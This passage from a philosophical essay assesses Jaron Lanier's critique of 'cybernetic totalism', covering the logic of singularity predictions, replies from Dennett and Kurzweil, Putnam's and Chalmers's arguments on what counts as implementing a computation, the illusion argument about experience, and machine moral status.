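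Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Machines could outthink people while cells remained hard to engineer. Biologists could learn to redesign bodies at will while people stayed in charge, and Lanier's fear that the rich will become a separate species is one such scenario. Either development could happen in 2120 instead of 2020. The claim that life afterwards is unimaginable is close to Vinge's.

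The four claims are separate, so all four together are less likely to be true than any one of them. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is one in sixteen. They are probably not independent, because very capable machines would also help biologists, but a reader who finds the full scenario incredible may still think part of it is likely. Machines had not overwhelmed people by 2020, but this refutes only the version with that date, which was not Kurzweil's.

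### Whether the prediction follows from the philosophy

Lanier wrote that the predictions of Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler follow "directly and, it would seem, inevitably" from an outlook that Dawkins and Dennett had expressed most sharply. He also wrote that the five other beliefs "must precede acceptance" of the cataclysm. In effect, he claimed both that anyone with the outlook is committed to the prediction and that nobody can accept the prediction without it. The Emergent Epistemology Salon, a reading group that discussed the essay in November 2007, questioned both claims.

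Lanier immediately hedged the claim about commitment. He said he had no idea what Dawkins and Dennett thought of the cataclysm, and could not imagine such elegant theorists speculating about whether tiny robots would take over the planet. He asked whether they had noticed a flaw in the argument, and suggested one himself, that the prophets confuse ideal computers with real ones. If that is a flaw, the prediction does not follow. It is fairest to read "inevitably" as a challenge to Dawkins and Dennett to accept the cataclysm or say where the reasoning fails.

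Beliefs about evolution and brains do not imply a coming cataclysm. If evolution is a kind of algorithm and brains are machines it has built, then a machine with human abilities is possible, because billions of them already exist. It does not follow that engineers could build another one soon, or that its owners would let it take over. Evolution needed billions of years, and someone who accepted everything Dawkins and Dennett believed about it could consistently expect human engineers to need another thousand. Predicting a cataclysm within twenty years also requires assuming that faster hardware will bring better software. That engineering claim comes from neither evolutionary theory nor the philosophy of mind, and Lanier quoted neither man in support of it. In his 2001 talk, Dennett said that there is almost certainly a way to make almost every program on a laptop crash. He called bug-free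 software an ideal that engineers almost never achieve, which is very close to the flaw that Lanier had suggested to him.

A weaker version of Lanier's claim still holds. Someone who thinks that minds need an ingredient no machine could have can dismiss the prediction at once. Dennett, who doesn't hold that view, has to argue instead about how difficult the work is and how long it will take.

The claim that someone must hold all five beliefs to reach the prediction is harder to defend, because the predictions that people have called the singularity, or attached to it, depend on quite different assumptions.

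| Prediction | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Machines some day outdo people at all intellectual work | That a machine can perform any intellectual task a person can | Any view about experience, or about whether people are more than patterns |
| The same, by a date taken from the price of computation | In addition, that good enough software arrives on a similar schedule | Software that evolves by itself |
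| An intelligence explosion (Good) | That machines can design better machines, over many generations | Moore's law, and a Darwinian theory of creativity |
| Cheap redesign of bodies and materials, including Joy's engineered epidemic | Much better software for modelling biology and matter | Every belief about minds, experience and culture |
| A person survives as a program | That a person is a pattern which can move from one machine to another | The denial of experience, since few people would want to survive without any |
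| Nobody can foresee life afterwards (Vinge) | Minds far greater than human ones | Any particular date or route |

None of these predictions requires the belief that information is the ultimate way to understand reality, or that experience is unreal or unimportant. Only the prediction of survival as a program requires anything as strong as the belief that people are patterns of information. The others require only that machines can do the work. A person who believes in immortal souls, for example, could accept that a machine might one day design better chips than any engineer.

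Kurzweil is a real example of this. He agreed with Lanier that consciousness is the most important question about what exists, and thought a world in which nobody experienced anything "may as well not exist". He granted that a consistent scientific worldview could leave consciousness out, because no instrument can detect it, and concluded that philosophy has to deal with it instead. He also denied that programmers could simply set up a huge evolutionary algorithm and wait for intelligence, since he expected them to copy the methods of the brain. He referred to "cybernetic totalists" such as himself, but said he did not accept the description.

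Lanier could answer that Kurzweil's respect for experience doesn't change his forecasts, which seems true. The same machines arrive on the same dates whether or not experience matters. But this means the prediction doesn't depend on denying experience, so Lanier had no reason to list that denial among the beliefs it requires. The denial could still affect how much people mind if the prediction comes true.

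### Dennett's reply

Dennett answered Lanier in Edge's Reality Club in the autumn of 2000. McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, quoted part of the answer for a discussion group of humanities scholars. Dennett asked what Lanier was accusing the totalists of. They might be "hopelessly wrong" because their dream is impossible, or dangerous because they could succeed, and these two charges call for different warnings.

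He found the same tension in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a 1976 book by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. But he also offered Lanier a way to combine the two accusations, which he considered the best reading of the manifesto. On that reading, the totalists are wrong, but people who take them seriously will create something evil that is different from what the totalists dreamed of. The summary is generous and accurate. Lanier did not expect superintelligent machines, but he did expect people waiting for them to put up with bad software and perhaps let it run their society.

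Dennett also warned Lanier about his admirers. He wrote that Weizenbaum had made important, reasoned criticisms but had attracted a crowd of intellectuals who understood almost nothing about the technology and saw him only as an ally against "the Godless Machines". Dennett said the same people would love Lanier's message, and suggested that Lanier's criticisms deserved readers who would try to understand them.

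Dennett was less patient elsewhere in the reply. Du Pasquier (2002), in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, quotes him as telling Lanier to "Grow up and do some real criticism, worth responding to." Du Pasquier adds that Dennett dismissed the hope of soon achieving physical immortality through cell repair as a foolish technocratic fantasy that bizarrely underestimates how complex life is. This last point is Du Pasquier's paraphrase in an email, so it is more reliable for Dennett's conclusion than for his exact reasoning.

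If the paraphrase is accurate, it counts heavily against "inevitably", because Dennett held much of the outlook but rejected one of the best-known hopes people had drawn from it. The complexity of life was also one of Lanier's reasons for expecting biological engineering to be slow and expensive. But immortality is only one product of the merger between computing and biology, and we cannot tell from the remark whether Dennett expected machines to overtake people. Someone could think cells are too complicated to repair in the near future and still expect superintelligence by 2050. The remark also does not correct anything Lanier wrote about Dennett's view of minds. It may even apply to Lanier, who thought the richest people might one day become nearly immortal.

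### Whether anyone holds all six beliefs

Kurzweil accepted the prediction of a singularity but rejected the denial of subjective experience. Dennett apparently rejected at least part of the prediction. Neither of these leading examples held all six beliefs, which gives some support to the charge that Lanier was attacking a combination of views that nobody holds.

Several critics accused Lanier of misrepresenting the views he attacked. Kurzweil protested that the manifesto mischaracterised many of them, including his own. An editor's comment in Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"* summed up the argument, admittedly without charity, as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded". The editor recalled Lanier telling him years before that his extropianism was "contaminated by compassion and humility", and complained that Lanier still assumed that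 people who want to go beyond the human condition must hate humanity. Before the manifesto appeared, Crocker had already accused Lanier, in *Re: MEDIA: Forbes ASAP*, of a "straw man parody" of Dennett, and compared him to someone who hears an explanation of rainbows and points to one in the sky to prove that they exist.

But many of the people Lanier was criticising recognised themselves in his description. On the extropians list, Fehlinger called the bundle a "familiar complex of ideas". Fabulich thought the essay "a really excellent summary" and defended the belief about information. Molloy (2000) quoted another list member, Greg Burch, who found it a fairly well-informed critique of transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. Anders Sandberg, who published a survey of the singularity's meanings nine years later, was less enthusiastic. Moss (2000), in *Re: "Cybernetic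 Totalism?"*, quoted him as saying that Lanier's target was an "*unconsidered* ideology" of technological salvation or doom. Sandberg partly agreed that there was a lot of badly thought-out material of that kind.

These reactions make it hard to argue that Lanier invented his opponents, although they come from a small group of enthusiasts and don't show what computer scientists in general believed. They also support the half of his bundle that concerns predictions about technology much better than the half associated with Dawkins and Dennett. Molloy matched the term to a set of ideas about the singularity from Kurzweil, Moravec, Drexler and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, all known for predictions about technology. Molloy did not list Dawkins or Dennett, and Blume, who was sympathetic to Lanier, acknowledged that Dawkins might not subscribe to "the full package" that others had built on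 his work.

Lanier had anticipated the charge. In the essay, he denied that his opponents formed "a completely unified block" and noted numerous variations of the Darwinian prediction, with some of the most dramatic coming from writers such as Kevin Kelly and Robert Wright. So he was describing a tendency, which can be real even if no individual shows every part of it, just as people can speak sensibly of Romanticism without supposing that all Romantic poets held the same opinions.

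This defends the term well but "inevitably" poorly. If cybernetic totalism is a tendency, people who hold some of the beliefs should be more likely to hold the others, and a survey of computer scientists in 2000 could have tested that. Lanier offered only his impression that a large number of friends and colleagues believed in some version of the cataclysm. If the beliefs instead form a chain of reasoning, one person who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion without contradicting himself is enough to show that the reasoning fails. Lanier described the beliefs as a loose family of views when he was being fair to his opponents, but as a logical chain when he wanted to hold Dennett responsible for Kurzweil's views.

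### The term in *You Are Not a Gadget*

Fabulich predicted in 2000 that the name "cybernetic totalism" "certainly won't catch on". It remained mostly Lanier's own, but he kept using it and applied it to more people. By the time he published his first book, *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), the Los Angeles Times article *Jaron Lanier: Loss of the virtual dream* listed it with "digital Maoism" and the hive mind as things he had warned about in several manifestos.

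In the book, Lanier used "cybernetic totalists" and "digital Maoists" for a tribe of technologists who, he thought, had become more influential than the rest. It included people who believed in artificial intelligence, the Linux community, advocates of open culture (who want creative work to be free to share and reuse), and the people behind web 2.0 (websites whose users supply the content). *It's like poetry, they rhyme*, a LessWrong essay comparing Lanier with Yudkowsky, quotes much of the passage. According to Lanier, the tribe's central mistake is to chop up a network of individuals so finely that it turns to mush, after which people care more about the network than about anyone in it.

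Lanier had already complained in his 2000 essay that once people reduce something to information, any particular arrangement of its bits seems unimportant. A website treats authors in much this way when it breaks up their writing and recombines the pieces without their names. Lanier also answered the complaint that he thought his opponents were wicked, writing that the members of the tribe were his lifelong friends, mentors, students and colleagues. He admitted that not everyone in these groups held every belief he was criticising.

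Even so, the link to the six beliefs had weakened. A photographer who lets strangers reuse her pictures need not believe anything about Moore's law or the merging of biology with computing, and she may love the particular people who use her work. In *Jaron Lanier: Something Doesn't Smell Right*, John Battelle, a co-founder of the Web 2 conferences, described Lanier as "chief critic of all things 'Web 2.0'", which is a different subject from the singularity. Weird Things' *jaron lanier vs. history and the singularitarians* (2010) judged an article that Lanier wrote for the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that summer less coherent than his earlier work, and took him to be claiming that people who share information on Twitter or Facebook basically do not exist. That paraphrase is hostile, but it shows how far the debate had moved from the six beliefs.

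A commenter on *It's like poetry, they rhyme* ran into the difficulty when he tried to sort four people by Lanier's divide. Yudkowsky and Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese programmer and politician, had both created open spaces for online discussion in which people can vote. The economist Glen Weyl had decided against creating such a space for his own community, and Lanier opposed online communities, even speaking against Wikipedia. Tang belongs with Yudkowsky by this trait, but the four might divide quite differently by whether they expect machines to surpass humanity, and the term does not determine which trait should count.

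Lanier's 2000 list was easier to test than his later use of the term. A researcher could ask whether Dennett or Kurzweil held each of the six beliefs, as their replies more or less allow, and one belief included a date. By 2010 the term covered anyone who seemed to value the network above its members, and Lanier had no comparable list for deciding who did. He also wrote that he worried less about what the technologists believed than about what their tools did to the people who used them. Researchers can study this effect without the label, for example by comparing how people see themselves before and after they join Facebook, but the results would not help determine whether machines will overtake people.

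## Whether minds are computations

Computationalism is the view that to have a mind is to carry out the right computation. If it is true, a computer running the right program would think and feel, whatever it was made of. Lanier offered two arguments against it. The first is that nothing is a computer except to someone who regards it as one, so computation cannot produce minds. The second is that experience cannot be an illusion, because an illusion is itself an experience. His manifesto gives each argument only a few lines, but Lanier had developed the first at length in *You Can't Argue with a Zombie* (1995).

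### Martians and the Macintosh

In the manifesto, Lanier doubted that Martians could necessarily tell a Macintosh from a space heater. Both use electricity and give off heat. People recognise the Macintosh as a computer because they can read its screen and know what it is for, but a Martian might be unable to read the screen and might not know the machine's purpose.

1. If a mind is a computation, there must be a fact about which computations an object carries out, and this fact cannot depend on anyone's point of view.
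2. Physics can explain everything a computer does without mentioning computation.
3. Scientists need some possible instrument that could detect a thing before they can say that it definitely exists, and no possible instrument could tell computers from everything else.
4. An object therefore carries out a computation only when someone interprets it that way.
5. Interpreting something requires experience, so computation cannot be what produces experience.

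Step 2 is plausible. Martians who recorded the state of every transistor could predict what the Macintosh would do next without ever thinking of it as a computer. But physics can also explain everything a chemical does, and nobody concludes that chemicals depend on an observer to exist. Lanier acknowledged this difficulty in a note, replying that instruments can at least detect chemicals, so chemicals "could be said to 'exist' more than computers do". The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3.

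He defended step 3 by asking how a device could detect computers. A device that detected only silicon chips would miss an alien computer built on other principles. He thought that a device that detected any pattern of physical changes matching some computation would be useless, because it would find computers wherever anyone pointed it. He described a meteor shower to show that such patterns are everywhere.

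### The meteor shower

Lanier tried the argument on a Dartmouth College class made up mostly of computationalists. He began with a familiar thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon devices that do the same job. The students agreed that nothing fundamental would change. He then replaced each silicon device with a piece of software. In Lanier's *Mindless Thought Experiments*, which repeats the argument for a wider audience, surgeons replace each neuron with a radio transceiver linked to a computer that simulates the missing cell. As more neurons are simulated, the simulated cells communicate directly with one another, and eventually the surgeons can discard the radios.

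The students still thought they would be themselves. They also agreed that the type of computer did not matter, because any general-purpose computer with enough memory can run the programs of any other. Even a computer made of Lego blocks would work. Lanier then took them through the following steps.

Lanier asked whether a meteor shower would be conscious if some possible computer could run data from it as a program equivalent to a person's brain. Someone could record the paths of the meteors as a long string of numbers, which is also the form in which a computer runs a program. The same string does different things on different computers, so one possible machine might run the meteor data as a program for working out taxes, and another as a program for calculating the odds at a racetrack. If a person's brain is equivalent to some program, there is also a possible machine that runs the meteor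 data as that program. Finding that machine would take an enormous search, but the search would end because the number of machines of any given size is finite.

Lanier expected objections and tried to answer each by enlarging the search. One objection was that the brain in the meteors has no surroundings. He suggested collecting more data and looking for a machine that also finds other brains and a world for them to live in. Another was that nothing happens until somebody builds the machine. He suggested looking for a machine, Ralph, that finds in the data a working copy of itself, Fred, along with all the brains. Turning Ralph off makes no difference to the meteors, so he saw no reason why their consciousness should depend on whether anyone had built Ralph.

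A list of positions might still seem too inert to be a mind. In *Mindless Thought Experiments*, Lanier therefore imagined measuring the movement of drops in a rainstorm over time and getting data that matched a brain in action. Raindrops barely affect one another, so he moved on to a swarm of asteroids, which interact through gravity. Anyone who had accepted every step would have to say that minds are everywhere, including in birth statistics and "the dimples of gummy bears".

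Some of the people Lanier argued with accepted that conclusion. Others thought he had made a mistake but disagreed about which step was wrong, and he took their disagreement as the real result. He claimed only to have shown that there is a problem, not to know where consciousness is.

One weakness is that the meteors contribute so little that almost any other string of numbers would have worked as well. Suppose the program for a brain is *n* bits long. A machine picked at random would turn the meteor data into that program about once in 2^*n* tries, so the searcher has to choose one machine out of roughly 2^*n*. Specifying the choice takes about *n* bits, as much information as the program contains. The searcher also needs a copy of the brain's program to know when to stop. Lanier had ruled out machines with the answer built in because he thought they felt like cheating, but a search this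 long supplies the same information.

### Searle's wall and Putnam's rock

Two well-known philosophers had reached similar conclusions before Lanier. John Searle argued in 1990 that computation is not intrinsic to physics but assigned by an observer. Under the right interpretation, he wrote, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor. Lanier was "both bolstered and disappointed" to discover that others had preceded him, since he had wanted to publish the idea first. He thought Searle was less thorough than he was, because Searle did not completely rule out that some kind of computer exists objectively in the right context.

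Searle is better known for the Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces sensible replies. Searle grants that the man is carrying out the program and denies only that this amounts to understanding. In his wall argument, by contrast, he questions whether there is any fact about which program is running. Lanier considered the Chinese room outdated because it treats the head as a sealed box, whereas neuroscientists might one day see everything inside.

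Hilary Putnam, who had once championed computationalism, gave the most exact version in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). He claimed to prove that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, set out the proof and replied to it.

A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and a rule that determines which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 can be divided into seven one-minute stages. Light and gravity from its surroundings constantly change the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. If "A" means any condition the rock is in during the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and "B" means any condition it is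 in during the second, fourth or sixth, then the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does.

The same method works for any automaton of this kind, because one can always decide afterwards which conditions of the rock count as which state. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, a rock would have a mind. Putnam therefore concluded that computation cannot be the basis of a theory of mind. His proof has the same structure as Lanier's search for a machine to match the meteors, since in both someone looks at what the object did and then chooses an interpretation that fits.

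### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replied that carrying out a computation involves more than going through the right sequence of states. A pocket calculator that shows 5 when someone enters 2 + 3 would have shown 6 if they had entered 2 + 4. A piece of paper with "2 + 3 = 5" written on it also shows the right answer, but it would have shown 5 whatever anyone wanted to add. Only the calculator is adding, because its internal structure would have handled other numbers correctly.

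In Chalmers's definition, an object implements an automaton only if its physical states correspond to the automaton's states so that every transition in the rules would really take place. If the object were in a state corresponding to P, this would cause it to enter one corresponding to the state that follows P. This must hold however the object got there, and also for states it never enters. Putnam's rock fails both requirements because he matched it to only one run of the automaton, which computer scientists call a trace. If a lorry had shaken the ground at 12:03, the rock would have entered states to which Putnam had assigned no letter. And if the automaton also had rules for states C and D, nothing in the rock would correspond to them.

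Chalmers then found that his reply did not yet go far enough. The rock might contain a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays where someone sets it. A philosopher could then match the automaton's states that occur with the clock's states, and those that do not occur with the dial's unused settings. This makes every transition reliable, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton of Putnam's kind. Chalmers blamed the automata, which take no input and can follow only one path. He thought such a system would be more like a wind-up toy than a mind.

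Adding inputs and outputs helps less than one might expect. One device might print zero for any number it is given, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints zero. They behave identically, but only the second does any arithmetic. Chalmers showed that if the first device also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it counts as implementing the second. He found this counterintuitive, and it would mean that what happens inside a mind hardly matters as long as the behaviour is right.

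His solution was to describe each state by its parts, such as the cells of a computer's memory or the neurons of a brain. He called a machine described this way a combinatorial-state automaton. To implement one, an object needs a separate physical region for each part, and a change in any region must affect the others as the machine's rules require.

| Automaton | What is enough to implement it |
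|---|---|
| No inputs, states without parts | A clock and a dial |
| Inputs and outputs, states without parts | The right behaviour, a dial and a record of all inputs |
| States made of many separate parts | For any object that could exist in practice, the right causal connections among its parts |

The last row includes a qualification because Chalmers found another way an object could pass the test without having the right structure. Each of its parts could store the previous contents of all the parts. An object with three parts would then triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after a hundred steps. One with as many parts as a brain would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity. Chalmers thought that even these impossible objects should not count, but he left the exact reason to later work.

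### Whether the reply answers Lanier

Chalmers was answering Putnam and Searle, but his condition also applies to the meteor shower. If one meteor had taken a different path, the machine that Lanier's searcher found would have read slightly different numbers and almost certainly produced nonsense, whereas a brain that receives a slightly different signal usually produces a slightly different thought. The asteroids do affect one another, but only through gravity, so if one moved, the asteroids would no longer match the brain.

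This gives computationalists a principled reason to accept the silicon neurons and the software, which would have responded correctly to signals they never happened to receive, and to reject the meteors, the raindrops and the asteroids. Lanier had complained that the rules his opponents used to block his argument became so strict that they excluded the brain. One rule allowed consciousness only in the smallest physical system that could do the computation, which a brain almost certainly is not. Chalmers's rule avoids this problem because brains easily satisfy it.

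Lanier had considered a similar reply in a note to the 1995 essay. He imagined opponents who say that a real computer, unlike his, does not need to know in advance what it will do, and he answered that they were giving computers "a mystical kind of free will". But a device can pass Chalmers's test without free will, even if its behavior is completely determined. For example, a thermostat that turned the heating on at 17 degrees would have left it off at 22.

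Step 3 of the Martian argument is therefore wrong, at least about complex computers. Martians could change the contents of one memory cell, watch what happened to the others, and repeat the test thousands of times. They would find many separate parts whose states depend on one another in precise and repeatable ways, which they would not find in a space heater. They could still fail to discover that the machine was storing a love letter, because that depends on English and the people who write in it. Lanier was therefore right that what a computer's symbols mean depends on a culture, but wrong to infer that whether the machine is computing also depends on one.

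He also argued that the Martians would first have to decide which piece of the universe to examine, and that human guidance might influence that choice. This is true, but a biologist also has to decide where a heart ends and its blood vessels begin, and hearts pump blood whether or not anyone has made that decision.

A better objection is that Chalmers's condition might be the wrong one for experience. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argued that over a limited time every open system, meaning one that its surroundings can affect, implements the trace of an automaton running a program. This is weaker than the claim he had given up, that a rock implements every automaton, but it matters if what someone feels depends only on what actually happens in their head. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Suppose a surgeon blocks a connection in someone's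 brain that is idle at the moment. Everything still happens as it would have, but the brain could no longer respond correctly to a certain signal, which never comes. It is hard to believe that the person's experience would change, yet on Chalmers's account the computation has changed. Chalmers wrote that the argument needed a full treatment.

Lanier raised the same difficulty using the example of a disk. Suppose a computer runs the programs for several minds and their surroundings and saves a record of everything that happens to them. Running the programs again would only do what copying the record would do, so he asked why the second run should contain experiences when the disk on a shelf does not. Chalmers can answer that the second run would have gone differently if someone had changed an input, while the record would have stayed the same. This explains why only the run is a computation,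 but computationalists have yet to explain why possibilities that never occur should determine whether a system feels anything.

Lanier also objected that if every computation of the right kind produces a mind, there would be too many minds. Each person would come with many slightly different ones, made of the same brain plus or minus a few pieces, or even the brain plus a plate of pasta. Chalmers accepts a mild version of this. He expects that one computer running two sufficiently complex AI programs would have two minds, and he gives a similar account of the Chinese room, where the man has one mind and the system of symbols he operates has another. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that theories of implementation such as Chalmers's also allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once, so if computation is enough for a mind, that system might have several. Shagrir counts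 this against computationalism, though one could also regard it as merely strange.

Chalmers called his definition the easy half of the job, because it establishes that computers really compute but leaves open whether the right computation produces a mind. A critic can accept the definition and still argue, as Searle did about the Chinese room, that computing does not amount to understanding.

### Whether experience could be an illusion

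Lanier's other argument, which does not depend on what computers are, is that experience cannot be an illusion. In an illusion, something seems to someone to be other than it is, as a straight stick seems bent when half of it is under water. Whenever something seems a certain way to someone, that person is having an experience. So if experience were an illusion, someone would have to be having an experience, and experience would be real. Lanier wrote that experience "is the only thing that isn't reduced by illusion".

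Lanier directed this criticism at Daniel Dennett, often rudely. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. In a 1995 essay, Lanier wrote that Dennett was obviously a zombie, and that zombies can be detected only if they are philosophers. By 2000 he thought that his opponents did have experiences and denied having them mainly because they enjoyed annoying people. These jokes make Dennett's view sound sillier than it is.

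In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett accepted that people see colours, feel pain and enjoy music, but denied that these events have the special properties many philosophers give them, such as being impossible to describe and being known with certainty by the person who has them. He also accepted that things seem a certain way to people, but he disputed Lanier's premise about what seeming is. On his view, for the stick to seem bent is roughly for a person to judge, or be inclined to judge, that it is bent. A brain can form such judgements without any extra ingredient, and in principle so can a machine. People's judgement that they have an inner light no science could explain is also something for science to explain, and it may be false.

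Dennett supported this with cases in which people do not know their own experience as well as they think. In one, two professional coffee tasters have stopped enjoying the coffee they have tasted for years. The first says that it tastes the same as ever but he no longer likes that taste. The second says that he would still like the old taste but no longer gets it. Dennett argued that neither man can find out by introspection whether he is right, because a change in the taste and a change in his reaction to it could seem the same to him. If the taste were a private object that each man knew perfectly, he should be able to tell which had changed.

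The example of the coffee tasters shows that people can be wrong about their experiences, especially when they compare them across years, but not that the coffee tastes of nothing to either man now. Many readers of Dennett have felt, as Lanier did, that a judgement about a taste is not the same as the taste. But Lanier's argument proves less than he needed. Even if both its premises are true, it follows only that experience exists. A computationalist can agree and say that experience is what certain computations are like for the system that carries them out. The argument refutes the claim that there is no experience, but few people who expected a singularity had to make that claim.

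Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that experience is real, and he attributed it even to people who claim not to have any. Scientists can match brain activity with what a person reports, but he thought that any device for detecting experience itself would have "philosophical assumptions built into it". He noted that most of us assume other people are conscious but disagree about animals and machines. So someone can share Lanier's view of experience and still think that a machine might have it.

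Lanier disputed little of the science. In the 1995 essay, he expected a completed neuroscience to find an exact match between the state of his brain and the content of his experience, and he wanted to own a device that would let him stimulate any pattern of his own neurons. He thought this neuroscience would yield a perfect theory of what people experience but would not explain why there is any experience at all. Dennett would have predicted the same experimental results, but the two disagreed about whether those results would leave anything unexplained.

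The essay ends with Lanier's own theory, which he compared to a radio dial. One can divide the world into objects in countless ways, and physics does not favour any of them. An alien might put a chair and somebody's thought of a chair in the same category and never notice either separately. Lanier suggested that consciousness is the selection of one of these ways, so that people find themselves among chairs, words and brains. He admired the theory because it gives experience a role without interfering with science. For the same reason, it makes no testable predictions. He imagined someone asking whether there is one dial for each person or one for the universe, and replied that the question was not sensible, although a theory of who is conscious ought to answer it.

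### Lanier and Yudkowsky in 2008

The disagreement came up again in 2008, when Lanier and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded a conversation. *It's like poetry, they rhyme* includes a transcript of the key passage. Lanier began with a mathematical picture in which everything science can study forms an endless continuous field, with one extra point apart from it. The point represented experience, which he called a separate channel of knowledge and "not subject to empirical study".

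Yudkowsky asked Lanier whether he would have lost or gained something if a "super Dennett", or even a "super Lanier", appeared the next day and explained consciousness to him. Lanier called the question absurd. Yudkowsky asked whether he was simply ignorant of how consciousness works or was making some other kind of claim. Lanier replied, "I don't think consciousness works. I don't think consciousness is a machine." He then corrected himself, saying he did not know what it was. He said he did understand the workings of many parts of the brain, had built models of some, and had worked on software that recognised faces better than he could.

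Yudkowsky asked Lanier where, if he did not know how consciousness works, he got his confidence that nobody could explain it to him. Knowing that, Yudkowsky said, would be very deep positive knowledge about the subject. Lanier laughed and said he had been having this argument for decades, and that it was like talking to a religious fundamentalist, because he was the one saying he did not know. Yudkowsky replied that someone who does not know but is willing to find out is doing science, while someone who does not know and will not allow an explanation is practising religion.

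Lanier said he had not claimed this. He was distinguishing what people experience, which science can study, from the fact that there is experience at all. He repeated that consciousness is the only thing that would not be reduced if it were an illusion, and said it is therefore absurd to approach it with the methods that work for everything else.

Yudkowsky was right that ignorance is no evidence that an explanation is impossible. People once did not know how living things grow from a seed or an egg, and many concluded that no mechanism could do it. But we can sometimes know that a method will not answer a question even when we don't know the answer. A judge who cannot decide whether a prison sentence is fair still knows that measuring the prisoner's weight will not help. Lanier claimed to know something of this kind, and Yudkowsky's question does not show that such knowledge is impossible.

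Lanier needed a reason to believe that experience is beyond explanation, and the one he gave was the illusion argument. That argument supports only the claim that experience exists. Nobody can coherently doubt that they are thinking, for example, yet psychologists explain a good deal about how people think. Philosophers have tried to supply the missing argument, including Chalmers, who argues that an account of what the brain does would always leave open why doing it feels like anything. Lanier did not provide such an argument in the conversation, so he had no good answer to Yudkowsky's question.

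### The circle of empathy

Even if no instrument can detect experience, people still have to decide how to treat things that might have it. Lanier pictured this decision as a circle that each person draws around themselves and the beings they treat more or less as equals, with empathy, respect and rights. Everything that seems less alive or less important stays outside. He thought that, roughly, liberals want to expand the circle and conservatives want to contract it. He used the circle to ask whether computers might one day belong inside it, and reported that many of his colleagues were sure they would.

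Kurzweil liked Lanier's phrase "circle of empathy" but understood it differently. He took the circle to mark what a person considers to be "me". He observed that people identify only weakly with their toes and hardly at all with the contents of their intestines, but often include the people they love. Lanier's circle is instead about whom it is wrong to hurt, and a person can think it wrong to hurt a stranger she regards as completely separate from herself.

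Lanier gave practical, aesthetic and political reasons for leaving computers out of his own circle. He conceded that the decision about where to draw the circle, including his own, was "ultimately a matter of faith", and he expected some future Kant to prove that the argument about machine consciousness can never be settled. After this concession, he could argue only that including computers had worse consequences, not that colleagues who included them were mistaken about the facts.

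He developed that point in a later interview with the online magazine UnHerd. He said he presumed the interviewer had an inner life but could not know it. Since there is no proof either way, he thought that people should consider the effects of each belief, and that anyone who wants humanity to survive has practical grounds to believe in people rather than machines. He compared this to Pascal's argument, which he did not accept, that one might as well believe in God in case there is a heaven and a hell.

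Pascal's argument is often criticized for leaving out gods who might punish belief, and Lanier's is open to a similar objection because he considers only harm to people. If a machine could suffer, leaving it outside the circle of empathy would harm it. Lanier also treats faith as the only alternative to certainty, but evidence can be good without being conclusive. Other people have brains like ours, share our ancestry and cry out when they are hurt, and dogs are similar enough to us in these ways that most people are confident they feel pain. A chatbot trained on human writing will describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any, so its words are much weaker evidence of pain than the same words from a person.

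AI companies began to take opposite sides of this question in public in 2025. That April, Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its own models. In August it allowed some of them to end conversations with persistently abusive users, while saying it was highly uncertain whether they had any moral status. The same month Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, published *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He argued that there was no evidence that existing systems were conscious, and that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious because users would campaign for their rights. His reasoning is close to that of Lanier, who also worked for Microsoft. Anthropic's precautions inconvenience people very little, so its position is compatible with putting people first.

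### Conscious machines or capable ones

Most of the predictions called the singularity do not require any machine to be conscious. In Good's intelligence explosion, for example, the quality of a machine's design for its successor does not depend on whether the machine experienced anything while producing it. Chalmers set consciousness aside when he assessed the case for an explosion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He measured intelligence by what a system can do, and observed that systems which behave as if they were superintelligent will transform the world whether or not they are conscious or truly understand anything.

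This also answers the Martian objection to the singularity. Even if Lanier was right that nothing is a computer except from a human point of view, a robot described as a mass of moving atoms would still build whatever it builds, and by his own second step physics is enough to explain how. He could reject the prediction on these grounds only if some tasks were impossible without experience. Lanier did not believe that. He foresaw no obstacle to a complete scientific account of thought and behaviour, and joked that he must seem monstrous to his opponents because he claimed to have experiences and yet acted just like them. His case against capable machines therefore has to rest on what he said about software.

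Consciousness matters to the hope of escaping death by uploading, which means transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Lanier pointed out that Hans Moravec and others hoped to carry out the neuron-replacement experiment on themselves, and that this would save them only if machines can be conscious. If machines cannot be conscious, a patient who uploads dies, and the family may not find out, because the imitation left behind would behave exactly as the patient would have and would tell them that the operation had gone perfectly.

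The idea of gradually replacing a brain with software was, in part, less fanciful than it sounds. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil described software by the researcher Lloyd Watts that modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing and matched human performance in subtle experiments. If surgeons used similar software to replace those regions in a living patient, and then replaced the rest of the brain, anyone who thinks software cannot be conscious would have to explain what happens to the patient's experience as the replacement proceeds.

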